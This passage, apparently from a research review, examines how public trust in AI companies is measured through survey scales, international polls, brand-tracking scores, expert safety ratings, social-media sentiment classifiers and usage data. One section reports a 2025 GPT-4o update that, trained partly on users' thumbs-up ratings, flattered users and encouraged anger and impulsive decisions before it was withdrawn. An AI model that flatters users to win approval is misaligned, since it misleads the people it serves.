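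Alpha can also be high because the items repeat one another. McGrath and colleagues cut the 12-item scale to three statements: that the respondent is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable and that the respondent can trust it. These three had an alpha of 0.97, compared with 0.95 for the full scale. With only three items, an alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.9 between them, so people were answering almost the same question three times. The short version is convenient for experiments that measure trust every few minutes, but it has no item on integrity.

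Even so, trust scores on the short scale were lower for an AI assistant that behaved dishonestly. McGrath and colleagues described an assistant that either recommended the best phone plans or promoted plans whose sellers had paid for a higher ranking. Average trust was 5.3 out of 7 for the honest assistant and 2.9 for the dishonest one.

Alpha doesn't show whether people would give the same answers later. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) tested 150 German students twice, about a month apart, on the original 12-item scale behind the Japanese version. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80. That is far above the 0.3 to 0.4 that Converse found on several policy issues, partly because the scale averages 12 answers. But Converse waited two years, and students are not the general public. The scale also measures attitudes to AI in general, so people's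 opinions of particular companies may be less stable.

### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because their participants' ratings of the two were almost perfectly opposed (correlations of about −0.95). Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this holds for AI. They showed 1,485 Americans videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot. One of the two behaved well and the other badly, for example by failing to slow down for a pedestrian or saying that the sky is brown.

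The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. A model with a single factor fitted badly: its comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and should be at least 0.95, was 0.89. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust reached 0.95, but missed the recommended level on another index of fit.

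The distinction between trust and distrust matters because people with different attitudes can get the same combined score. For example, a writer might trust a chatbot with poetry but have caught it inventing references, and so rate both trust and distrust at 5 out of 7. A newcomer with little basis for either might rate trust at 3 and distrust at 2. The usual combined score is about 4.2 for both, even though the writer's view is based on experience and the newcomer's may soon change.

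However, the two factors may come from the wording of the items. All the trust items in the scale are favourable statements and all the distrust items are unfavourable, and some people respond differently to the two kinds whatever the subject. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could explain their result, as do McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors.

Results from other scales make the wording explanation more plausible. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, surveyed 3,689 Japanese people about AI in general, and the favourable and unfavourable items again formed separate factors. Stein and colleagues found the same split in their scale but attributed it to wording. In their analysis, one general attitude accounted for 79% of what the items had in common, and wording for 21%. If the items split this way both when people judge a chatbot and when they judge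 AI in general, the split is weak evidence for something special about distrust.

Scharowski and colleagues report one result that is harder to explain by wording. Positive emotions while watching the videos correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the two correlations should be about the same size. A better test would reverse the wording, with statements such as "the system is not deceptive", and check whether the items still grouped by subject.

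Respondents also seem to make fewer distinctions than theorists do. Mayer and colleagues separated benevolence from integrity, but in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), ratings of the two for an AI system correlated at 0.97 after correction for measurement error, so the researchers merged them. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found a single factor for both, alongside factors for competence, emotional trust and perceived risk. People may ask only whether an AI system works and whether it is on their side. They might separate benevolence from integrity more readily for a company, because a company can break a promise.

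### When scores from two countries can be compared

Someone in Jakarta and someone in Toronto may trust a chatbot equally but give different answers. To compare the two countries, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of trust give the same answers on average wherever they live. The usual model of an answer is

answer = τ + λ × trust + error

where λ, the loading, is how much the answer rises when trust rises, and τ, the intercept, is the answer's starting point. If the loadings are equal in both countries, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether heavy users trust AI more. To compare averages, they need equal intercepts too. Suppose that politeness adds half a point to every favourable answer in one country. Its average will be half a point higher even if its people trust AI no more than anyone else.

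To test this, researchers force first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across countries, and check how much worse the model fits. A fall of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index (CFI) is the usual warning sign. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) did this for a scale of support for military AI in nine countries. Equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.002, but for the single-factor version of the scale, equal intercepts lowered it by 0.015. The paper therefore advises caution in comparing the countries' averages. Sun and colleagues found similar results for trust in generative AI in China and the United States, where the loadings matched but only some of the intercepts did.

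Many comparisons between countries don't test whether the scale works the same way in each one. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that Germans were more positive about AI than Serbs by 0.56 points on average, but warns that nobody had tested this for the two countries. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, repeated its analysis without the items that few people in some countries had answered and got nearly the same results. The study acknowledges that this doesn't show the questions meant the same thing in every language.

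Older international surveys have the same problem. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) cites several tests that World Values Survey measures failed, and it uses its own country scores on social liberalism as a ranking, not as measurements. It treats comparisons within a country, such as those between graduates and people who left school early, as much safer. These comparisons only require the two groups to interpret the questionnaire in the same way.

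These tests require several survey questions, but the best-known international figures on AI come from single questions. With only one question, nobody can tell whether two countries differ in trust or whether people in one give higher answers at the same level of trust.

### High trust in Asia, low trust in English-speaking countries

Stanford HAI drew its main comparison from an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. In Singapore, 81% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) shows a similar pattern in ChatGPT's net scores from Morning Consult's tracking polls. The scores range from +80 in Nigeria to +3 in Canada, with India at +73 and the United States at +18.

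One possible explanation is acquiescence, which may be stronger in some countries than in others. The Ipsos survey provides a way to limit how much it could explain. Suppose that Indonesians really trusted their government no more than Americans do, and that a share *a* of them agreed with any statement. Then

a + (1 − a) × 0.31 = 0.76

and *a* would be 65%. Those people would also have agreed that AI makes them nervous, but fewer than half of Indonesians did. Even if acquiescence accounted for half of the Indonesian sample, 52% of the other half would have to trust the government to reach 76%. That is still 21 points above the American figure.

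Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half were nervous about it, while those in North American and European countries tended to be less excited and more nervous. People who agree with everything would instead say that AI makes them both excited and nervous.

Response styles other than acquiescence could also matter. Some people may be reluctant to criticise their government to a stranger, which would raise reported trust in it without raising reported nervousness about AI. Others avoid taking a side. When Ipsos asked about AI companions in a separate survey, 18% of Japanese respondents said they didn't know, the highest share of any country, so Japan's low trust in its government on AI (32%) may partly reflect caution in answering.

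The wording of the question can also change a country's result substantially. In a Pew survey from the same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", 13 points more than trusted it to do so "responsibly" in the Ipsos survey. That gap is too large to ignore when ranking countries that are a few points apart, but it is much smaller than the 50-point gap between Singapore and the United States.

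Online samples are another concern. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about using AI at work. They measured trust as willingness to rely on AI's output and share information with it, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition. Overall, 53% trusted AI, but in most North American and European countries the figure was between 40% and 48%. Trust was much higher in India, China and Nigeria, where more than 80% said they used AI regularly at work.

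However, the Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than Nigerians in general. The researchers report that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, but people who answer online surveys may differ in other ways. Stanford HAI notes that across whole populations, AI use is higher in richer countries, the reverse of what this survey found for employees. The results probably apply more to office workers who are online than to Nigeria or India as a whole.

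American data give a rough idea of the size of this problem. Averaged over ten AI brands, net trust in the United States was about 10 points higher among college graduates than among other adults, and 11 points higher in cities than in rural areas. If the effects were similar in Nigeria, sampling only urban graduates would raise the country's score by about 20 points at most, compared with a 62-point gap between the two countries' scores for ChatGPT.

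All these problems affect comparisons within a country over time less, because people's habits of answering change slowly. Between April 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT's net score rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 10 in India, and fell by 1.4 in the United States. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people per brand and country each month, so the margin of error on such changes is roughly 8 points for the smallest samples and 3 for the largest. The Indonesian rise is therefore probably real, and the American fall could be chance.

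Much of the contrast between Southeast Asia and the United States is therefore probably real, although its exact size is uncertain. The labels "Asia" and "English-speaking countries" describe it poorly. Japan's net score for ChatGPT (+21) is about the same as France's. The Netherlands and Sweden, both at about +10, score below the United Kingdom and the United States, although Laughlin writes that distrust is almost entirely concentrated in the developed English-speaking world.

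### Company scores and people with no opinion

Morning Consult also scores individual companies and products in the United States by asking whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing". It sells the tracking data to businesses. The net score includes people who have no opinion, but the last column of the table leaves them out.

| Brand, March–April 2026 | Trust | Distrust | Don't know | Net score, everyone | Net score, people with an opinion |
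|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +43 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | +16 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | +12 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +31 |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about −2 | about −10 |

Meta AI and Anthropic have the same net score, but the opinions behind it differ. Most Americans have a view of Meta AI, and they are close to evenly divided. Few have a view of Anthropic, but among them, people who trust it outnumber those who distrust it by nearly two to one. Their net score of +31 can't be used to predict what everyone would think if they knew the company, because people who have heard of it are probably more interested in AI than others.

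Laughlin's claim that AI is one of the most distrusted of the 198 industries Morning Consult tracks also depends on the choice of base, because the ranking counts distrust only among people aware of each brand. Among them, 37% distrust xAI, which ranks it fifth of about 3,200 brands. Among all adults, 11% distrust xAI and 30% distrust Meta AI. AI as an industry ranked tenth, with average distrust of 25.5%, but the top ten also included waxing and hard seltzers (alcoholic fizzy water), and most differences around tenth place were a fraction of a percentage point.

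Growing familiarity with a brand can look like growing trust in it. Gemini was the only one of ten leading AI brands whose net score rose markedly over the year, by six points. If 14% of Americans had newly formed an opinion of Gemini, and had split in the same proportions as those who already had one, its score would have risen by six points (0.43 × 14) without anyone changing their mind. Comparing the share of "don't know" answers in the two years would show whether this happened.

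A product can score higher than the company that makes it. ChatGPT's net score in the United States was +18, twice OpenAI's. People may like the chatbot more than the company, or may not know which company makes it.

### How outside experts rate the companies

The public can see little of how AI companies test their models or protect them from theft. Two outside ratings try to assess this directly. For the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and plans for controlling very powerful AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

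Public trust and expert grades agree only in part. xAI is near the bottom of both lists, but Gemini has a clear lead in public trust even though its maker came third on safety. Meta AI and Anthropic have the same net public trust score but very different expert grades. Gemini may benefit from trust in Google's older products. Laughlin suggests this happens in Japan, where Google Search is the most trusted brand. People who trust Google for search have little reason to know how it tests its models for dangerous abilities.

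The disagreement doesn't prove the public wrong, because doing "the right thing" covers much more than preventing catastrophes. The grades are also judgements by the institute's experts, who depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and the institute has a stake in the debate.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, is narrower and easier to check. It scores companies out of 100 for disclosing specific facts, such as where their training data came from. In the 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. A high score shows that a company is open, which helps others judge it, but a company could earn points by fully describing a careless safety process.

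### When the score becomes the goal

A company can raise its trust score by behaving better, but advertising is easier. For example, 73% of answers about Anthropic were "don't know", and its net score was +8. If advertising gave another 20% of Americans an opinion of the company, and they divided like those who already have one, its net score would rise to +14 without any change to its models or safety work.

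OpenAI has documented a case in which approval became a target in training. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Users liked the new version in tests before the launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days, and later wrote that the new thumbs-up signal had probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up measures satisfaction with an answer, not trust in a company, but it has the same problem, because users reward what pleases them in the moment and a model can learn to please them without becoming more honest or useful.

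Campaigners who want the public to trust AI companies less have a similar temptation. They can test messages until they find the one that lowers a company's score the most, and a misleading message may work as well as an accurate one.

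## Sentiment on social media

People post about AI companies without being asked by a pollster, so answer options and question order can't influence what they write. They have also posted every day since ChatGPT appeared, whereas Bentley-Gallup interviews people once a year. But researchers who use posts can't choose who posts or what they post about, and they have to infer each writer's opinion from a few sentences.

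### From posts to a percentage

The platform a study uses largely determines whose opinions it measures. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 20 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) about AI products and the companies behind them. They warn that people there are probably more technical than most users and took up AI earlier. *Echoes in the Sky* (2026) reports that early research found mostly left-leaning users on Bluesky.

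Opinion can also differ between communities on one platform. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) analysed 3,789 Reddit posts, of which 66% expressed negative emotion. Posts in teachers' communities were more likely than those in students' communities to say that AI helps learning (32% vs 13%) and that it harms learning (55% vs 40%).

On platforms without topic forums, researchers search for keywords, which can bring in unrelated posts. "Gemini" is also a star sign, and "Claude" is a man's name. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) read 100 tweets for each of their keywords to check for other meanings. They had to train a separate classifier to distinguish tweets about GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, from tweets about aircraft copilots.

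Posts have become harder to collect. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ended the free access that academics relied on, and Reddit began charging for large-scale access. Miyazaki and colleagues' data stop in March of that year. Many researchers now use third-party archives of Reddit, which have gaps. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found 849,603 posts but left out 21% because users or moderators had removed them. If moderators remove angry posts more often than others, the remaining posts look calmer than the discussion was.

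Next, researchers remove duplicates and automated accounts, or bots. Miyazaki and colleagues excluded retweets, then used Botometer, a program that scores how automated an account looks, to check only the 127,547 accounts with more than five tweets. They classed 10.4% of these as bots. The bots made up less than 1% of all accounts in the data but wrote at least 17% of the tweets.

Estimates of the proportion of bots vary widely. With the same cut-off score, Miyazaki and colleagues classed 31% of active accounts as bots in a second collection of tweets. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) cites a finding that about 47% of accounts in activist discussions on X were bots, and that these bots distorted the sentiment of the humans who interacted with them. Bot detectors also miss people who paste in text from a chatbot. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify such posts,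 and online pollsters have the same problem.

After classifying the posts, researchers usually report each label as a share of all posts. Someone who posts 500 times therefore counts 500 times. *Echoes in the Sky* collected 38.5 million Bluesky posts for a study of opinion on Donald Trump. Its authors wrote an average of 28.2 posts each, with a standard deviation of 256.1. A person with 100 posts is 100 times as likely to be behind a randomly chosen post as a person with one, so the average output of the writer behind a random post is

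(28.2² + 256.1²) / 28.2 ≈ 2,350 posts

That is more than 80 times the output of the average author. Miyazaki and colleagues reduced this problem by counting each person once when they compared how much different occupations talked about AI.

A single event can also dominate a sample of posts. *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (2025) classed 45% of about 112,000 posts on X as negative. A typical month had about 2,300 posts, but September 2024 had 46,087, or 41% of the two-year total. The 45% may reflect that month's argument more than opinion over the whole period. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that online videos about contested subjects such as AI art also drew many comments.

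### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest way to classify posts is to count words from a list. *From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010) used a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. The list included the noun "will" as a positive word, so thousands of tweets counted as positive because they contained the verb. VADER, a popular tool built for social media, adds rules for negation, emphasis, capital letters and emoticons, and scores each post from −1 to 1. It still easily misclassifies sarcastic posts such as "Great, another safety promise", which contains no negative word.

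Sentiment tools often score the same posts differently. Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, scored tweets containing the word "jobs" with VADER and with TextBlob, a tool trained on film reviews. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.54.

A trained classifier learns from posts that people have already labelled. A large language model can instead work from a written definition of each label. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, compared the two methods on Reddit posts that expressed trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of posts given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of posts deserving a label that get it):

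F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best trained classifier averaged 0.77 over the four labels, and the best language model, GPT-5.1, averaged 0.80. The test had only 446 posts, so the 0.03 gap could be chance. The researchers also picked GPT-5.1 from 31 set-ups tried on the same posts, which tends to inflate the best score. In practice, language models have the advantage of needing few or no labelled examples, though researchers still need some to check the models' accuracy.

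The figures behind the average vary widely between labels. The last two columns of the table compare people's labels for a sample of posts with GPT-5.1's labels for all 230,576 posts.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of sample, labelled by people | Share of all posts, labelled by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 44% | 26% |
| Trust | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 36% | 31% |
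| Neither | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 17% | 41% |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 3% | 1% |

Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that trust modestly outweighs distrust on Reddit, but in the posts that people labelled, distrust was more common. The known errors of the model that classified the full collection can't explain the reversal, because in the test it detected distrust more reliably than trust, which should have increased distrust's lead. Either the labelled sample was not typical of the full collection or the model performed differently outside the test. The five-point lead for trust is weak evidence until someone finds out which.

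Accuracy is measured against human labels, so the figures also depend on how well the people labelling posts agree. Pessianzadeh and colleagues had five people label each post and discarded posts on which no three agreed, so the F1 scores describe performance on the clearer cases. All five agreed on only a quarter of the remaining posts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

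Agreement was better on a simpler question. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had three people judge whether 150 posts were positive, neutral or negative about a chatbot. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. A language model scored an F1 of 0.82 against the majority's labels.

### Product, company and stance

Suppose a programmer writes, "Claude fixed my code, these companies scare me." The post is positive about a product and negative about AI developers. A tool that scores the whole post may average the two opinions and rate it neutral, hiding both. Researchers therefore have to specify the target of the opinion (what it is about) before they classify posts.

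Finding names in a post is fairly easy. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had a language model pick out every mention of a company or model, and in a check of 397 posts it almost always assigned the right company. But the name may not be the target of the sentiment. "OpenAI is down again" names a company but complains about a service. The programmer's post expresses fear of AI developers but names Claude and no company. Under Rahimzadeh and colleagues' rules, it would count only as a post about Claude, and a correct classifier would label it positive, so the data would not record the fear.

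The opinions most relevant to trust in developers are the hardest to detect. Pessianzadeh and colleagues tried to identify the reasons behind trust, including competence and integrity, which resemble two of the judgements in Mayer and colleagues' model. On posts where most labellers agreed on a reason, the leading language models scored 0.88 to 0.89 for competence but only 0.19 to 0.29 for integrity. Few people wrote about integrity, and labellers often disagreed about it. A time series built on these labels could track complaints about wrong answers fairly well but might miss a loss of faith in a company's promises.

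Even with the right target, a post's tone can differ from its stance, which is whether the writer is for or against the target. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but opposed to Trump. A post can also suggest a stance on a target it doesn't mention. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example "Romney will be a terrible president", which suggests that the writer favours Barack Obama.

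Tone and stance can also differ in posts about AI policy. Someone who writes "I'm terrified, and Amodei is right to ask for a slowdown" supports the proposal despite the negative tone. "So proud of everyone who quit OpenAI" sounds positive but is probably a criticism of the company. Still, researchers have often used tone to measure stance. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) lists several examples, including a study of Brexit.

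People agreed less about trust and distrust than about sentiment, perhaps partly because trust and distrust are closer to stance than to tone. A reader can often see that a post is angry but has to infer whether the writer would still rely on the company. The two studies also had different people label different posts, so the gap between 0.42 and 0.71 is only a rough guide to how much harder trust is to label.

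### Correcting for classification errors

O'Connor and colleagues expected a classifier's errors to cancel out over many posts. Random errors do, but a classifier can also be wrong in one direction more often than in the other. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of negative posts as negative (its sensitivity) and 85% of other posts as not negative (its specificity). If the true negative share is *p*, the classifier will report

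measured share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

A classifier that catches 80% of negative posts and wrongly flags 15% of the rest reports 28% negative when the true share is 20% (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.28). When the true share is 30%, it reports 34.5%. A ten-point rise appears as 6.5 points because the classifier multiplies every change by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.80 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.65 here. The two kinds of error cancel out only when the true share is about 43%. The classifier overstates the share of negative posts below that level and understates it above.

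Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A measured 28% becomes (0.28 − 0.15)/0.65, or 20%, which is the true share. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. If their classifier had the error rates in this example, the true shares would be about 18% and 48%, a rise of 29 points rather than 19.

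The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If a researcher estimates specificity from 110 posts that aren't negative and gets 0.85, the margin of error is nearly seven points. A measured 28% would correspond to a true share of 13% if the true specificity were 0.80, and to 26% if it were 0.90. This uncertainty depends on how many posts people have labelled by hand, so it remains even in a study of millions of posts.

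The correction fails when error rates change over time. This can happen when users invent new slang and jokes, or when an event fills a forum with news reports that sound negative but express no opinion. Suppose the true negative share stays at 20% while specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.78. The classifier then labels 33.6% of posts negative. A researcher who corrects this figure with the old error rates gets 29% and wrongly reports a nine-point rise in hostility.

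To prevent this, researchers would have to label a new random sample by hand in every period and estimate the error rates again. Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked their sentiment classifier on 150 posts from a collection covering more than three years. That is fewer than 50 posts a year, too few to show whether the classifier's accuracy changed.

### What studies of AI talk have found

In the largest recent study, *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's launch. They classified each tweet's stance towards ChatGPT, then identified users' occupations and countries.

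| Study | Data | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyazaki and colleagues | 3.1 million tweets, January 2019–March 2023 | Sentiment towards generative AI, by users' occupation | Mostly positive; illustrators very negative |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users, November 2022–February 2023 | Stance towards ChatGPT, by occupation and country | More critical over time, mainly because sceptics joined |
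| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits, November 2022–June 2025 | Trust and distrust, labelled by GPT-5.1 | Trust 31%; distrust 26% |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits, October 2022–December 2025 | Sentiment towards named companies and models, labelled by a language model | Negative 38%; positive 20%; neutral 42% |

Miyazaki and colleagues' findings are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how enthusiasm can mislead. Cryptocurrency was the AI-related topic that grew most and had the most positive sentiment after ChatGPT's release, and some of that optimism probably came from people who had something to sell.

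Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that programmers and people with mathematical jobs tended to join the conversation about ChatGPT early and speak well of it, while people who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. Average sentiment in any other series could therefore change because different people are posting, even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, if 100 programmers post in the first week and 70% are positive, and 100 writers then join them, of whom 30% are positive, the overall share falls from 70% to 50%. Probability polls largely avoid this problem because they select respondents at random.

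The same process could explain why Reddit posts about OpenAI and Google became more negative between 2022 and 2025, while those about Anthropic became more positive. From late 2023 to late 2025, the positive share of posts about Anthropic rose from about 20% to 35%, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. The largest improvement around a single release came with Claude 4 in 2025, when Anthropic also made its programming tool Claude Code generally available. In samples of 100 posts on the themes that changed most, mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 before the release to 64 after.

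These people may have liked a tool without thinking about the company's conduct. The trend may also reflect satisfied programmers joining the forums rather than earlier critics changing their minds. Either way, it doesn't measure American public opinion, since most Americans have no view on whether to trust Anthropic.

### Whether posts track polls

O'Connor and colleagues produced the most influential early result in social-media polling. They collected a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 and compared the ratio of positive to negative tweets containing the word "jobs" with Gallup's index of economic confidence. The correlation was 0.73 when they averaged the ratio over 15 days. Sentiment in tweets about Obama had the same correlation with his approval rating in 2009.

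Other correlations in the same study were much weaker. Changing "jobs" to "job" reduced the correlation with economic confidence to 0.10, and using "economy" gave 0.07. Sentiment towards Obama had almost no relationship with election polls in 2008 (−0.08). Adding tweets to a forecast based on Gallup's figure from a month earlier raised its correlation with economic confidence only from 0.80 to 0.81.

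Conrad and colleagues tested whether the relationship lasted. They used a different survey of consumer confidence, from the University of Michigan, for which O'Connor and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.64. With the same settings for 2008 and 2009 they got 0.65, so the original calculation was sound. They then extended it to later years:

| Year | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014, to June |
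|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

These figures vary erratically from the start, whereas a relationship that faded as Twitter changed would show a gradual decline. The result for 2008 and 2009 also depended on an apparently minor choice about how to calculate sentiment. When Conrad and colleagues subtracted negative tweets from positive ones and divided by the total, instead of dividing positive by negative, the correlation fell from 0.65 to zero.

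Conrad and colleagues sorted the tweets by topic, expecting the relevant ones to match the survey more closely. The correlation was 0.71 for job advertisements and 0.42 for irrelevant tweets, such as those about Steve Jobs, but only 0.17 for news and politics. The best results also required comparing tweets with a survey taken 50 days later, and nobody had a good explanation for why tweets would predict public opinion seven weeks ahead. They found no evidence that the original relationship was more than chance.

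Social media series about AI have not passed even the first of these tests, because polls with identical questions are too rare to calculate a useful correlation. Gallup found that Americans became less negative about AI and more willing to trust businesses with it between 2023 and May 2025. Over much the same period, Reddit posts about OpenAI and Google grew more negative. Both trends may be real, since they concern different targets, but using Reddit to predict the polls would have given the wrong direction.

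### Fast reactions and new arguments

Posts are more useful for showing what a product's users are reacting to, and how quickly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the negative share of Reddit posts about the company rose by ten percentage points. Some users complained that their writing and programming routines no longer worked, while others mourned GPT-4o as a companion. Many of these complaints became less common after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 a few months later. An annual poll could have missed both changes.

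Reading the posts can also correct a misleading sentiment score. The sharpest fall in sentiment that Rahimzadeh and colleagues found followed the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, when the negative share rose by 16 points. Posts in the comparison periods rose from 119 to 2,253, and many of the new users were angry that the service kept failing under the demand. A reader who saw only the score could mistake that anger for dislike of the model. Other users admired the model's technical quality or criticised its censorship of political subjects.

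Social media can also reveal the views of groups too small for most polls to measure. A survey of 1,000 adults might include one or two professional illustrators, but Miyazaki and colleagues found enough of them on Twitter to learn that many objected to companies using artists' work to train AI. These illustrators had chosen to post, so their tweets can't show how common the objection was in the profession. To find out, a pollster could ask a random sample of illustrators about it, using wording from the tweets.

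## What people do: use, votes and protest

Behaviour offers a check on polls about trust in AI, because using AI, or voting on something connected with it, has consequences that answering a poll doesn't. The check works only if the behaviour and the poll concern the same thing, and they often don't.

### Use despite distrust

In an *Economist*/YouGov poll of 13–16 February 2026, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all (YouGov, 2026). These shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans had used AI despite having little or no trust in it. But only 23% used AI regularly, and there is no contradiction in trying a chatbot once and disliking it.

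NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) allows a better estimate because it breaks down trust by how often people use AI. NORC, the research centre behind the AP-NORC polls, surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025.

| Use of AI in personal life | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust in information from AI | Expect AI to make society worse over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 31% |
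| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 47% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 63% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 65% |

The share of adults who used AI without much trust in its answers was

0.21 × 20% + 0.16 × 27% + 0.26 × 44% ≈ 20%

That is about a third of users. The other two-thirds trusted the tool at least to some extent, so their use fits what they told NORC. But the last column shows that nearly half of weekly users thought AI would make American society worse.

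Many more Americans have used AI than say they trust the companies that make it. In one survey 63% had used AI, while in Anthropic's survey 15% trusted AI companies. Even if everyone in that 15% had used AI, another 48% of Americans would have used it without saying they trust the companies. The two surveys had different samples, so the figure is rough, but using AI without trusting AI companies is clearly common.

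Between April and November 2025, daily use of AI rose from 15% to 23% at work and from about 15% to 21% in people's personal lives. Some people use AI because their employer expects it, but that can't be the whole explanation for the increase, because personal use rose too.

Another reason to keep using AI is that one person's refusal has very little effect on the company. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and one who deletes her account in protest mainly loses a useful tool. She could keep the account and still vote for a law restricting the company, because a law would bind everyone. Her use of the chatbot is therefore poor evidence that she doesn't mean what she tells a pollster about regulation.

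NORC suggests that familiarity with AI builds trust in it but, as with the British figures on AI companies, trust could instead lead people to use AI more. Education could also increase both use and trust. Among graduates, 78% used AI in their personal lives and 61% trusted its information, compared with 50% and 41% of people with no education beyond high school.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question the same people at least twice and see whether new users became more trusting. NORC asked about trust only in November. Even when pollsters repeat the question, national totals are too imprecise to show the effect. The share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell by 13 points between April and November. If trust among all those new users had risen from the average for non-users (20%) to the average for occasional users (56%), overall trust would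 have risen by 0.13 × (56 − 20), or less than five points. That is close to the margin of error for the difference between two polls of this size.

### How much AI matters to voters

Whether people act on a worry depends partly on how prominent it is in their minds. The best way to measure this is to ask them to name the most important problem without showing them a list, because a list reminds them of issues they wouldn't have raised themselves. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of voters in an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena said the most important issue in their vote for Congress was AI and data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, doesn't say whether voters saw a list.

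Few people chose AI even when pollsters listed it as an option. After the election of 3 November, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1% of respondents said AI drove their vote, and its founder called AI "the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). People should be more likely to choose a minor issue when it is listed, so the share who would have named AI without a list was probably no higher.

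Polls that ask about AI directly give a very different impression:

| Poll, 2026 | What voters judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue in their vote | Under 1% AI and data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |
| TrueDot.ai, 29 October | Most important issue in their vote | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
| AP Voter Poll, election | Importance of AI data centres to their vote | About 25% crucial |
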